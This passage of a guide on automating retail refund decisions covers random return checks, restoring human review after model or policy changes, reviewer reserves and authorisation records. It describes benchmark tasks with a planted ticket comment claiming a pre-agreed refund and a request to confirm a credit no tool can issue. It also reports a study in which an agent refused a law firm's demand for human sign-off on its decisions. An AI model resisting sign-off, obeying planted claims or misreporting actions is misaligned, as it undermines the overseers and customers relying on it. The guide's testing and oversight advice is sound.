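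As a compromise, the retailer could ask for returns at random. If it asked one in 20 customers claiming between $30 and $200 to send the item back with a prepaid label, it would request 200 returns a month, at $10 each, for a total of $2,000. A customer with one honest claim would seldom be asked, while someone making ten false claims would have a 40% chance of being asked at least once, and someone making 100 would almost certainly be. If the item doesn't arrive, the retailer should question the customer rather than automatically refuse the refund.

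Human review is still useful when the reviewer can see more than the photograph. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor quoted in the Workers' Daily article, suggests that software handle ordinary small claims while people review those involving frequent refunders, new accounts or large orders, comparing the photograph with dispatch videos and delivery records. In a case like Hengshan, the reviewer would also need to see which accounts share an address.

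### Other changes that make old evidence lapse

Full review should return at once if the system or its rules have changed and the retailer has not tested the new combination. If the same system is applying the same rules to a different mix of claims, extra audits are usually enough.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model without warning | Full review at once |
| The retailer plans to install a new model version | The old version continues while the new one runs in shadow mode |
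| The retailer revises its refund policy | Full review at once for the claims the revision affects |
| The retailer adds a product line | A person decides its claims until the retailer has tested them; extra audits if the products closely resemble existing ones |
| Claims rise for a seasonal peak | Extra audits, and no increase in the limit |
| One kind of complaint suddenly rises | Full review of that kind, and extra audits of the rest |

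A new model version can be more capable and still lose a behaviour that the retailer relied on. Before shadow mode, the retailer can run the new version through a fixed set of tests. These could check the rules in *trajectory-judge* that an agent must read the policy for the item ordered and refund exactly the authorised amount. They could also include the six refund and support tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026). In one, a customer's comment on a support ticket claims that staff have already agreed to a full refund, and the agent must not confirm it. In another, the user asks the agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue one. The retailer should withhold some tests from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the model to pass them.

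**A revised policy.** Suppose the retailer shortens the period for reporting damage from 30 days to 14 for purchases after 1 May. For several weeks it will receive claims under both rules, and the system could apply either rule to the wrong purchase. The old reference answers are also wrong for the new purchases, so someone has to redo them before the retailer can retest the system. Claims that do not depend on the reporting period can stay automated.

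**A seasonal peak.** If claims double in December, the exception queue grows to 4,000 and needs 800 hours of review, but the four reviewers have only 520. Gift buyers and temporary couriers also make the old evidence less reliable, so this is a risky time to shorten the queue by raising the limit, even though that would be the quickest way. Fraudsters may also be more active. Forter's marketing chief, writing in TechRadar's *AI image tools*, says that over Christmas 2025 the company stopped a $1.5 million operation that used altered damage photographs, though this is again a vendor's account. The retailer should arrange more staff in advance and test the system on claims from the previous December.

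Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers* reports that Zomato, an Indian food delivery company, became suspicious when complaints about smashed cakes suddenly increased, and found that many of the photographs were AI-edited. Counting claims by product and reason would have shown the same increase without anyone judging a picture. An increase can also have an innocent cause, such as a new box that doesn't protect the cake, so the retailer should investigate before treating customers as suspects.

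Restoring review protects only later claims, so the retailer also has to search its log for decisions made since the change and correct the wrong ones. It should restore review as narrowly as the evidence allows. After one man's fraud in Hengshan, some sellers stopped sending durians and cherries to any address in the county, so honest residents could no longer order them from those sellers.

### Keeping people who can take over

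A plan to restore review requires enough trained people to carry it out. Once the retailer reaches step 4, its four reviewers have a total of 520 hours a month. Full review takes 667 hours, so they would be 147 hours short even if all audits stopped. At two minutes per simple claim, that would leave about 4,400 customers a month waiting. The retailer needs at least two more trained people whom it can call back from other work within a day or so.

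They also need current knowledge of the products. Staff who had handled the goods knew how cotton tears and what pieces a broken mug should leave. According to Gulf News' *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*, the café received a picture of spilled drinks and noticed that the writing on the cups did not match its own and that the drink contained sago instead of the boba the customer had ordered. A temporary reviewer would probably miss such details.

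Blind audits of ordinary claims keep reviewers in practice when they would otherwise see only exceptions. The reserve staff should do some of these audits every month, and the retailer should switch off automatic payment for a day once or twice a year as a drill. If the queue is still growing at the end of that day, the retailer has too few people for its plan.

A shortage of reviewers is more serious for a benefits agency, because new caseworkers have to learn the law and families may have no money while they wait for a decision. An agency that cannot restore full review within days should automate fewer decisions to begin with.

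### Who authorises a reduction

The manager whose budget benefits from fewer reviews should not approve the reduction alone. At the retailer, the person responsible for refund losses could decide jointly with someone responsible for how customers are treated, after a third person outside the project has checked the calculations. A public agency needs a senior official accountable for wrongful denials to approve the reduction, and a lawyer to confirm that the law allows the automated decision.

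Any reviewer who sees a serious fault should be able to switch off automatic payment, but only the people who authorised it should be able to switch it back on. Robodebt continued for almost three years after a compliance officer wrote to the head of the department about its problems.

The authorisation record can fit on a page or two. It should state:

- the types of claim and the maximum amount, and the decisions that still need a person
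- the versions of the model, instructions, thresholds and policy
- the number of claims checked, how the retailer selected them, the errors found in each direction and the upper bounds
- the largest loss the retailer is prepared to accept before it notices a fault, and who would bear it
- the conditions for going back, the staff who would take over and the date the permission expires
- the names of those who approved it, and any objections

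The record should include the objections, because a later reader will want to know whether a failure was foreseeable. It should also name who supplied each piece of evidence.

*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) describes a simulated dispute in which a law firm wanted a person to sign off every decision by its document-review agent. The agent, a model fine-tuned for the study, refused, citing 99.1% agreement with weekly spot-checks of about 2% of its decisions. That figure has the same weakness as the retailer's 98% agreement rate.

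A supplier has a more obvious interest in the outcome, especially if it charges for each claim the system handles alone. It may also choose which cases to test and which failed runs to leave out. The retailer can use the supplier's results to decide whether a trial is worthwhile, but the retailer's own staff should draw the random sample and decide the reference answers. The person checking the calculations should work from the original log.
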